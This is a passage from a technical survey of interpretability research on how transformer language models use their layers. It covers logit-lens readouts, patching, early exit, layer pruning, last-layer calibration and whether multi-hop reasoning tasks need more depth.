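Wiegreffe and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they ran both patching and readouts on the same tasks in Olmo. The state at the last position controls the choice from layer 24, but the letter's score rises most at layers 26 and 29. They suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the encoded choice into higher scores for the right token. A patched state still passes through those layers, while a readout applies the unembedding directly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal locate the Hard Decision Layer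 by the steepest change in a readout, so in Olmo their method would probably select layer 26 or 29 rather than layer 24.

The gap between control and readability disappears with unusual labels, because the patch has to transfer the label itself and not just the position of the correct option. How far control precedes readability therefore depends on what differs between the donor and receiver.

The readout and patching figures agree at layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, but this is weaker evidence. The readout figure is the average layer of first crossing on MQuAKE. The patching figure is the layer at which more than 40 percent of answers switch on Agarwal's prompts, which include plurals and chemical symbols as well as facts. Agarwal also tested only every second layer. These differences could hide a real gap of several layers, and it would be easy to measure both figures on the same prompts.

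For fixed answers, the same model's transition layer probably comes late because it is strictly defined, so it is poor evidence of a real delay between when the answer becomes readable and when it controls the output.

For parts of speech, no comparison is possible yet. The closest results come from Agarwal's prompts about past tenses and participles, where the relation determines the grammatical form of a verb. They don't test whether a determiner controls the output at an earlier layer than a noun does in ordinary text. To test this, one could use pairs of prompts that end in the same word, one that the model continues with "the" and one that it continues with a noun, and patch the hidden state at the last position of the "the" prompt into the noun prompt. If "the" ranks first at layer 5 of 32 only because the lens defaults to common words, patching at that layer should leave the noun in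 place. If the model has already settled on "the", the patch should replace the noun with it.

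## Stopping early and removing layers: what the layers after settling do

A program that always writes the top-ranked token could skip every layer after the settling layer and write the same token. How much computation this would save depends on how many tokens settle well before the last layer. The skipped layers may also have effects that don't show in the top-ranked token.

### How many layers come after settling

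Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, refer to settling as a saturation event. Using the logit lens, they counted these events for 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text in a 24-layer GPT-2 and in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained only on Wikipedia articles. Grouped by depth, their percentages are:

| Settling layer | GPT-2 (24 layers) | WikiLM (16 layers) |
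|---|---|---|
| First half | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Second half, without the last layer | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Last layer | 34.2 | 15.2 |

In GPT-2, a third of the examples settle only at the last layer, so stopping early would save nothing on them. The average settling layer is 19.7 of 24 for GPT-2 and 9.9 of 16 for WikiLM. Stopping at the layer where each token settles would save about 18 percent of the layers in GPT-2 and 38 percent in WikiLM. The savings would probably be larger with a tuned lens, since the final token usually reaches rank 1 earlier under that lens.

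### The second and third choices settle later

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what the model does after the top token has settled. They extended the definition of settling to lower ranks, so that the k-th settling layer is the layer from which the token at rank k no longer changes. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text, using only positions where the top token had settled by layer 40.

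On average, the top token settled first, then the second choice, and so on down to the fifth, but this order is only a tendency. The researchers scored each position by comparing pairs of ranks, counting ties as violations. The average score was 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about 59 percent of pairs settled in strict order. The score was positive for 67 percent of positions.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, choosing the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on. In support, they trained a classifier to identify, from a hidden state alone, which rank the model was determining. It was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also moved hidden states between positions. In one text, the model's prediction of "artist" settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".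 Inserting the layer-25 state from "wanted" at the position of "the" made the prediction there settle at once. States from before the settling layer almost never had this effect.

That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks for a separate signal that the first task is finished. A state taken from the settling layer or later already ranks "artist" first, and that lead lasted in the original run, so it will often last in the new run even without such a signal.

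There is also a simpler explanation for the order. Suppose the top four tokens have scores of 10, 8, 7.5 and 7.3 after layer 40, and the remaining layers move each score up or down by at most 0.4. The top token stays first because it leads by 2 points, but the other three can still change places. If scores are closer together further down the ranking, as they often are, small late changes will reorder the lower ranks for longer. This would also explain why the top four tokens tended to settle in order, though less strongly, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. That model has learned nothing, so the result fits poorly with the idea of a series of decisions.

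The late layers affect the tokens ranked below the top one, which matters when a program samples from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. When the top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Part of the difference may come from the text, because a predictable passage could make the second-ranked token both settle early and be correct.

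### Early exit with a confidence threshold

An early-exit program has to decide during the run whether to stop. The usual method works like this:

1. Run the next layer.
2. Compute a readout from the hidden state at the last position.
3. Subtract the second-highest probability from the highest.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, write the top token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, return to step 1.

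Schuster and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2022, in their work on confident adaptive language modelling. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, give its threshold as

0.9 λ + 0.1 exp(−4 i / N)

where i is the token's position, N is the average length of the text up to the prediction, and λ sets how cautious the program is. With λ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.82 at the start of a text and falls to about 0.72 by position N. Caution at the start makes sense because a wrong word there affects everything the model writes afterwards.

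If the model stops at layer 24 of 32 for one token, layers 25 to 32 have no hidden state at that position for later tokens to attend to. The common remedy is to copy the layer-24 state into those layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues report that Schuster and colleagues found this copying does negligible harm.

Checking whether the prediction has settled takes a lot of computation. In GPT-2 XL, one readout multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix with about 80 million entries, whereas a whole layer has about 31 million weights. Checking after every layer would therefore take more computation than it saves. Savings counted in layers leave this out, so they overstate the time saved unless the program checks rarely or uses a test that needs less computation than a full readout.

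### Why hindsight overstates the savings

Finding the layer where an answer settles requires running every layer, because it requires knowing the final answer. At layer 20, a lead that will last can look the same as one that will disappear at layer 30.

In an invented example of early stopping, a 32-layer model processes 100 prompts. The top token settles at layer 20 for 72 prompts, at layer 30 for 8, and at layer 32 for the other 20. The program checks the margin between the two highest probabilities once, after layer 20. The margin exceeds 0.5 for 80 prompts: the 72 that have settled and the 8 that will settle at layer 30. It exceeds 0.8 for 40 prompts, and the top token will still change for one of them.

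| Stopping rule | Prompts stopped at layer 20 | Wrong tokens | Layers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 72 | 0 | 27.5% |
| Margin above 0.5 | 80 | 8 | 30% |
| Margin above 0.8 | 40 | 1 | 15% |

The hindsight figure includes the two layers saved on each of the 8 prompts that settle at layer 30. The looser threshold saves more layers than the hindsight figure but gets 8 percent of the tokens wrong. Reducing the errors to 1 percent halves the savings, because the program then also runs all the layers for 33 prompts that had already settled.

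Geva and colleagues built a stopping rule for WikiLM, which has 16 layers. The rule compares the most active feed-forward components at a layer with the pattern in examples that had settled there. Stopping by this rule produced the model's final token 94.1 percent of the time and saved an average of 3.2 layers in those cases. Stopping at the true settling layer would have saved about 6.1 layers, nearly twice as many, without any errors. Ordinary classifiers trained on the hidden state did about as well as the rule, with 94.4 percent agreement and 3.0 layers saved.

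Small mismatch rates add up over a text. If 95 percent of tokens match the full model's choice and mismatches are independent, a 20-token passage comes out unchanged only 36 percent of the time. Many of the changes may be harmless, such as "big" for "large", but an agreement rate does not distinguish such changes from a wrong digit in a calculation.

*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* reports the best exit layers for each word class in translation. These layers were also identified in hindsight, so they show where a program could have stopped. A program that knew only the word class would make errors if it used them to decide when to stop.

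### Replacing the remaining layers with a linear map

Instead of reading the intermediate state as it is, Yom Din and colleagues first estimate what the skipped layers would have produced. For each pair of layers l and m, with m later than l, they fit a matrix A that minimises

‖A h_l − h_m‖²

summed over 9,000 sentences. Multiplying by A then stands in for all the layers between the two. If m is the last layer, the method resembles the tuned lens, but it imitates the final hidden state rather than the final probabilities, and ordinary linear regression is enough to fit it.

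The map greatly improved the early readouts. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, its top token matched the final one for 28 to 45 percent of positions in the early layers, and up to layer 44 it was more than 20 percentage points better than the logit lens at most depths. The researchers then used it with the confidence threshold above in two 24-layer models, choosing λ so that 95 percent of the top tokens matched the full model's:

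| Model | Layers saved without the map | Layers saved with the map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 (5.9%) | 3.3 (13.8%) |
| BERT | 3.5 (14.6%) | 4.8 (20.0%) |

Early exit also gave better results than stopping at one fixed layer for every token, so the confidence measure carries information about which tokens are finished. But a saving of about a seventh in GPT-2 is modest, given that one token in twenty changed.

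Yom Din and colleagues also tried replacing only one type of component from a given layer on. Replacing attention with a linear map, which cuts each position off from the others, did less damage than replacing the feed-forward networks or the normalisation steps. The researchers suggest that models often finish gathering context in the early layers and need late attention only in more delicate cases. Answers to factual questions may be such cases, since attention in the middle to upper layers retrieves them from the subject's position.

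Lioubashevski and colleagues tried a different signal in GPT-2 XL. Their program stops at the first layer where their classifier indicates that the model has moved on to the second choice. This method predicted the next word of the text correctly 40.0 percent of the time with about 16 percent fewer layers. The margin rule, at its most accurate setting, reached 35.9 percent with about 11 percent fewer layers. A looser setting of the margin rule used 27 percent fewer layers, but accuracy dropped to 31.7 percent. The researchers calculated these figures by running every layer and working out where the program would have stopped, so they did not test the effect of copied states.

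All of these savings come from models released between 2018 and 2020 or from small research models, so they are a poor basis for predicting savings in current models, which have had much more training and often have more layers.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined newer models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. They first compared the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

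Each layer's relative contribution declines somewhat simply because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the residual stream would have a length of about √l after l layers, so the next layer's relative contribution would be 0.22 after layer 20 and 0.13 after layer 60. This gradual decline cannot explain a sharp drop in the middle. The direction of the updates also changes at that depth, with layers just before the middle tending to cancel part of what is already in the residual stream and layers after it tending to strengthen it.

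The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this altered what each later layer added. If f_l is the normal contribution of layer l and f′_l its contribution in the altered run, the measure is

‖f_l − f′_l‖ / ‖f_l‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Each change was measured as the largest over all positions and prompts, so that a dependence that appears only occasionally would still count.

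Skipping a late layer still changed the probabilities of the token being predicted about as much as skipping an early layer. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer only at earlier positions, the predictions at later positions hardly changed, unless the layer was one of a few special ones at the very top. The paper's abstract reports that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on "output predictions", but the detailed results support this only for future tokens.

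Together, these results suggest that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the current prediction through small, largely independent updates. This agrees with the paper's logit-lens results, in which the readout starts to approach the final output at about the same depth. The results also suggest that copied states do little harm in early exit because later tokens make little use of what the skipped layers would have computed.

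The pattern is weaker in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, where later layers contribute more steadily, especially in the 14-billion-parameter version. Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, is a clear exception. Its early layers barely build on one another's results from previous tokens. From around layer 40 the model combines this information, much of it in a single layer, and the late layers contribute more than the early ones. Removing the second half of this model would remove the layers that do most of this combining. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds a third model family, OLMo 2.

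A layer that contributes little can still be useful. Among 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones scored better on a standard set of benchmarks, even after controlling for layer width. They suggest that extra layers allow the same computation in finer steps. To test this, they trained linear maps from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is consistent with the larger model spreading the same computation over more layers. The test covers only one pair of models.

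### Deleting layers for every token

Early exit drops layers only where a token seems finished. Pruning deletes the same layers for every token, including those that have not settled.

Removing a single layer usually does little damage. Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely increased perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust, which fits the idea that each of their layers makes a smaller change.

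From these and further experiments on eight models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- Detokenization, in which early layers combine nearby tokens into units with a meaning in context, so that "New" and "York" become a city.
- Feature engineering, in which the model builds up information about the task and the things the text mentions.
- Prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the model. The hidden states come closer to the form that the unembedding can read, and components push for particular next tokens.
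- Residual sharpening, in which the last layer removes leftover features that add noise to the prediction.

Csordás and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models are sensitive to skipping layers at both ends and tolerant of it in the middle. In the 32-layer models that Gupta and colleagues studied, nouns and one-token facts reach rank 1 at roughly layers 15 to 20, which fits the start of the third stage. Determiners reach rank 1 at around layer 5, which conflicts with this pattern unless they appear early only because the tuned lens defaults to common words.

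According to Csordás and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) went much further, removing half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its MMLU scores, although its maths scores did suffer. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU may hide a good deal of damage, because the model only has to rank one letter above three others. A worked solution to a maths problem may take a hundred tokens, so even a small error rate per token can spoil it. Maths may also need more layers because each step depends on the one before, so the difference in scores alone does not show why removing layers hurts maths.

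Lioubashevski and colleagues raise a related objection to pruning studies, most of which judge a pruned model by its top token. Removing layers could leave that token unchanged but disrupt the ranking of the others. This would matter for open-ended writing, where programs usually sample a token instead of always taking the top one.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) computes a single number for how much of its depth a model uses, based on how the residual stream accumulates. Across eight models, those that used a smaller share of their layers could lose more layers before perplexity rose substantially, though the paper treats this result as exploratory. The measure was a poor guide to which layers to remove, and a simpler score computed separately for each layer worked better.

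### Do the last layers sharpen or spread the probabilities?

The settling layer does not reflect changes in confidence. If the last layer lowers the probability of "New" from 0.9 to 0.7, "New" stays at rank 1, but sampling will produce a different token three times as often.

Lad and colleagues describe the last layer as sharpening the distribution, but several other results suggest the opposite. Curth and colleagues gave models from several families, with up to 14 billion parameters, short stories about relatives that ended in phrases like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In the middle and later layers, the logit lens showed family words such as "grandson" with high probability, and the readout grew more certain with depth. In the final layers of almost all the models, it became less certain again, and the total probability of the family words fell. Curth and colleagues suggest that these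 layers may improve calibration, so that tokens given a probability of 80 percent are right closer to 80 percent of the time. They also cite a 2024 study of factual recall by Lv and colleagues, who concluded that the final layer has an "anti-overconfidence" effect.

The last layers can also change the answer. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, ranked the correct word first up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers but only 10 percent of the time at the final layer, where it often ranked a fill-in-the-blank line higher. The researchers attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in the model's later training.

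The logit lens may exaggerate the effect, because the probabilities it reads from intermediate states can be too extreme. Balogh avoids most of this problem by comparing the output of GPT-2 Small with and without the feed-forward network in layer 12, its last layer. He grouped 204,800 tokens by how many of seven particular neurons were active, which he takes as a sign of how routine the context is. With none active, the network raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points. With four active, it raised the probability by 1.4 points, but it lowered it by 0.4 points with five active and by 2.0 points with all seven. All seven were active for 38 percent of the tokens and none for only 206 tokens, so over the whole text the network lowered the average probability of the correct token by about 1 point.

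The network can still help the model. With all seven neurons active, it moved more correct tokens into first place (7,674) than out of it (3,530). Training also penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, so losing a little certainty on easy tokens is worthwhile if it prevents a few very low probabilities elsewhere. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, and the last layer changes these to 0.85 and 0.05. The average probability falls from 0.48 to 0.45, but the total penalty also falls, from 6.7 to 4.6 bits.

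Geva and colleagues found a similar effect in layers 23 and 24 of their 24-layer GPT-2. Some of the strongest feed-forward contributions there lowered the leading token's score, mostly when the text was very short or the next token was easy to guess. These contributions seldom changed which token ranked first.

Balogh's results come from one small model, but they suggest how both descriptions of the last layer could be right, since the same network raised the correct token's probability in unusual contexts and lowered it in routine ones. If larger models behave the same way, their intermediate readouts will be overconfident on the easy tokens, where an early-exit program is most likely to stop. A margin of 0.8 at layer 24 of 32 would then be weaker evidence than the same margin at layer 32. The program would need a separate threshold for each layer, set by checking how often a token with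 a given margin at that layer is still ahead at the last one.

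## Tasks of graded difficulty: whether harder answers take more layers

In the tuned-lens readouts of Gupta and colleagues, nouns appear in later layers than determiners, and "New" appears later than "York". These answers also differ in frequency, length and form, so their order does not show that later answers need more computation. A better test keeps the kind of answer fixed and varies only the difficulty of the task.

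Testing whether harder answers take more layers also requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the layers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) proposed measuring an example's difficulty by its settling layer. To find that layer, the paper classified the state after each layer by the labels of the most similar states from other examples. Defining difficulty this way guarantees that harder examples take more layers.

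### Family stories of two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of family relations, or hops, that the model has to combine. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct next word is "daughter". The researchers generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops, with no irrelevant sentences. At every length, the answer is one of the same 14 words, such as "nephew" or "granddaughter". Each word is a single token, so the model has to produce the answer in one pass.

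The study covers 29 open GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to measure the total probability of the 14 family words and check whether the right one ranked first.

In every model, the family words became highly probable about two thirds of the way through, around layer 21 in a 32-layer model. The depth varied between model families, with Phi-4 earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. These models have similar architectures and answered the same questions, so Curth and colleagues suggest that training aligned their hidden states with the unembedding to different degrees. If so, an answer can appear later in one model than in another without needing more computation.

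In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. But these models answered poorly, so they are weak evidence of how a model uses its layers when it solves the problem. The differences were clearest in Phi-4-Reasoning (40 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), and Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers each), where accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

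The total probability of the family words also rose earlier for short stories, even though the model doesn't need to combine any relations to know that a family word should come next. Some of the delay on long stories may therefore come from their extra text and names. Testing two-hop stories padded with irrelevant sentences to the length of ten-hop ones would show how much.

Differences in final accuracy can also look like differences in timing. Suppose a 32-layer model's accuracy rises steadily from zero at layer 20 to its final level at layer 28, which is 80 percent on short stories and 20 percent on long ones. Accuracy reaches 10 percent at layer 21 for short stories and layer 24 for long ones, even though both curves rise over the same layers. Curth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing where the curves begin to rise, but the start of a low curve is hard to locate with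 100 stories.

The number of hops is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The family trees have only three generations, so long stories contain many siblings, and adding a sibling to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. In the paper's five-hop example, the first three sentences establish that Jim is Kenneth's grandson. The last two add a brother of Jim and a brother of that brother, so a model that used only the first three sentences would still correctly answer "grandson".

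Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on ten-hop stories drops sharply in the last layers, perhaps partly because of the prompt format. Its accuracy curve shows the layer at which the right answer becomes readable, but the model settles on a different answer for most of these stories.

### Where the relations come together

For the patching experiments, Curth and colleagues used stories that contained only brothers or only sisters. They changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the right answer from "brother" to "uncle". They put one hidden state from the original story into the changed one and measured how far the original answer recovered, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

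Recovery falls with depth at the changed word and rises at the last position, as it does in Agarwal's patches of country names. In the layers between the fall and the rise, other positions hold the information.

In longer stories, recovery at the changed word fell at earlier layers, especially for relations in the middle of the chain. Recovery at the last position also began to rise earlier on average. The models therefore seem to spend more layers on long chains by starting to combine the relations sooner. If so, a harder answer could take more computation and still become readable at the same layer as an easy one.

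This result is less secure than those from the readouts. Each setting had at most 30 stories, and GPT-2 Large (36 layers) showed a different pattern, in which information reached the last position later for longer chains. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more varied relations, the earlier fall at the changed word remained but the earlier rise at the last position did not. The average for long stories also includes more relations from the middle of the chain, and a two-hop story has none.

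### Models trained on the stories

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version, they trained only small matrices added to the attention components (a method called LoRA), and in the other they trained all the weights. They replaced the names with "Person1", "Person2" and so on, so that the models could not memorise relations by name.

Both the fully fine-tuned models and those trained with LoRA learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. In the fully fine-tuned models, the answers to harder stories became readable at later layers, most clearly in the larger models. With LoRA, the answers became readable at about the same depth for stories of all lengths.

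Patching, however, showed that both versions used more layers for longer chains, since they began combining relations earlier and finished later. The readouts missed this difference in the LoRA models, which means that two answers that settle at the same layer may still have taken different amounts of computation.

The fine-tuned models also began to combine relations at earlier positions in the story, before reaching the question about two people in the final sentence, so the layers at the last position do only part of the combining. The fully fine-tuned models used more layers for relations such as "father" and "uncle", which usually change the answer, than for siblings, which usually don't. Comparing relations within a story is useful because the result depends less on the story's length.

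The strongest evidence comes from fully fine-tuned models, but these had lost their other abilities. Full fine-tuning raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.2 to above 1,000, while LoRA raised it only to 14.5. The fully fine-tuned models also lost accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models did not. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had used all their layers for the chain lengths in training and had none left for longer chains. Overfitting to the training stories is another possible explanation.

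### Averages over whole answers

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a different conclusion. They tested twelve models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (everyday situations), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME 2024 (a high-school maths contest). They used three measures of effective depth, meaning the depth at which a model moves from building its answer to refining it:

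- Reinforcement: the layer where contributions stop cancelling what is in the residual stream, on average, and start strengthening it.
- Divergence: the layer where the KL divergence between the logit-lens readout and the final output drops below half its maximum.
- Overlap: the first layer where the readout shares more than 30 percent of its top five tokens with the final output.

These are the results for three of the models. Each cell gives the layers for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, in that order, counting from 1.

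| Model | Reinforcement | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | 18, 17, 18 | 21, 2, 25 | 24, 24, 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 28, 31, 31 | 41, 41, 43 | 46, 46, 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 44, 47, 47 | 61, 58, 60 | 62, 60, 61 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder problems. Differences between datasets are indeed mostly small and follow no consistent direction. From HellaSwag to AIME, the divergence measure rises by one to four layers in all six models with 1.5 or 14 billion parameters, stays the same in the three with 7 billion, and falls by one or two in the three with 32 billion. The measures are also unreliable. The value of 2 for the smallest model on GSM8K is implausible, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability, particularly in the two logit-lens measures.

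Averaging over all the tokens of an answer could hide an effect of difficulty. Suppose a 32-layer model writes 100 tokens per answer, 95 of which are routine and settle at layer 16. The other five carry the results of calculations and settle at layer 20 on easy problems and layer 28 on hard ones. The averages are

easy: (95 × 16 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 16.2

hard: (95 × 16 + 5 × 28) / 100 = 16.6

so a difference of eight layers shrinks to 0.4. With single-token answers, the full difference would be visible. Curth and colleagues offer this as one reason for the disagreement, along with the looser definition of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues, who found that later layers contribute less, also saw no deeper processing on harder questions, but they too averaged over the answer tokens.

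Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Curth and colleagues tested their own stories with measures of layer contributions like those in the two earlier studies, both at the last position alone and over all tokens. The results were mixed for the models without fine-tuning. The choice of measure therefore matters too. A contribution can have the same size and a similar direction whether it adds a routine detail or the decisive relation.

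A hard problem also need not contain tokens that are hard to predict, because a model that writes out every step of an AIME problem can replace one difficult prediction with many easy ones. In the study, the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to write long chains of reasoning showed no greater effective depth than the models they came from. Hu and colleagues infer that they reason better because they write more, not because they compute more per token.

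### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, avoid a single average by counting the tokens that settle late. They compare the readout q_l at each layer with the final distribution p using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D_l = H((p + q_l) / 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q_l)

where H is the entropy. In bits, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. A token's settling depth is the first layer where D_l is at most 0.5. If this layer lies at or beyond 85 percent of the model's depth, the token is a deep-thinking token. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the whole response.

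This settling depth is only the first layer at which the divergence falls to 0.5, and the divergence can rise above 0.5 again at later layers. The threshold is also fairly loose. When the final output gives one token nearly all the probability, D_l falls to 0.5 once the readout gives that token about 30 percent.

In one example response, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while results after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. The answer "13" settled in earlier layers after it had appeared in the text once. This fits the idea that a token needs fewer layers when the model can copy it, but the evidence is a single response.

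Chen and colleagues tested whether the deep-thinking ratio tracks accuracy in eight model settings on four sets of maths and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations of model setting and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two combinations. Longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594 between length and accuracy. The best measure of the model's confidence had an average correlation of 0.605 with accuracy.

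These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only five points and grouping removes most of the variation between individual responses. They also depend heavily on the choice of divergence. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the KL divergence. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reuses the definition, finds that the definition labels too many tokens to be a useful signal by itself.

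The ratio seems to give some indication of which responses to trust. Chen and colleagues measured it on the first 50 tokens of each response, then took a majority vote over only the half with the highest ratios. This vote was at least as accurate as a vote over all the responses. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reached 94.7 percent instead of 92.7, with about half the computation.

The ratio's correlation with accuracy does not show that harder questions raise the ratio. Models fail more often on harder questions, so if harder questions raised the ratio, we would expect high ratios to go with lower accuracy, but they mostly go with higher accuracy. A high ratio may indicate a concise response, in which a larger share of the tokens contribute to the answer. In the paper's example from AIME 2025, a correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, while a wrong one had 27,724 tokens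 and a ratio of 13.9 percent. The wrong response therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710.

The same model also had lower ratios but answered more accurately when its instructions asked for more reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that this setting spreads the computation over more tokens, and they caution that ratios may not be comparable across models or settings.

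### Minimum depth in theory

Mathematical proofs can show how many layers a class of problems needs. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) analyses a task in which the model follows a chain of references through a sequence. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current token and moving to the token after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

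Following k hops one at a time would seem to take about k layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can do it with

⌊log2 k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ten hops therefore take five layers, and sixteen take six. The saving comes from working at all positions in parallel. Once every position has stored the location of its one-hop target, it can look up the location stored there, which gives its two-hop target. Repeating the lookup gives four hops, then eight.

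The proof needs only one attention head per layer and hidden states of a fixed size, but it lets each layer perform arbitrarily complicated calculations on a single position. It also assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length.

This shows only that so many layers are enough. To set a lower limit, Sanford and colleagues assume that parallel machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. This conjecture is unproven but widely accepted. If it holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. The result applies when k grows as a fixed power of the text length, up to the square root of that length, and the size of the hidden states times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. It gives no minimum for a ten-hop story in a model whose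 hidden states have thousands of numbers.

The limit in small models trained on this task closely matched the formula. Four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the construction in the proof.

Training does not always produce such a short route. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), small GPT-2-style models looked up the intermediate entities layer by layer, and the depth they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. The experiments covered a different task from the proof's, with fewer than five hops, so they do not contradict it.

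The number of layers also depends on the construction. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. A ten-hop family story links eleven people, so this method would need 26 layers to check whether a path connects two of them, compared with five for the ten-hop task above. The tasks and assumptions differ, and neither number can be used to predict when "grandson" becomes readable in Llama-3.1-8B.

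The minimum number of layers for a class of problems has to cover the hardest cases, but a particular story may allow a shortcut, such as ignoring the siblings. The minimum also doesn't determine which layers do the work. If five layers are enough, a 32-layer model could use layers 3 to 7 or layers 18 to 22, or spread the work over twenty layers. It could also finish part of the work at earlier positions, then need several more layers to turn the result into a form the unembedding can decode. A first token of "New York City" that appears near layer 27 of 32 may therefore have needed far fewer than 27 layers of computation.

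Sanford and colleagues trained models of different depths on the same task, which is a more direct way to find out how many layers an answer needs. If a six-layer model can learn sixteen hops and a five-layer model cannot, learning the task requires the sixth layer, regardless of what a readout from intermediate layers shows.
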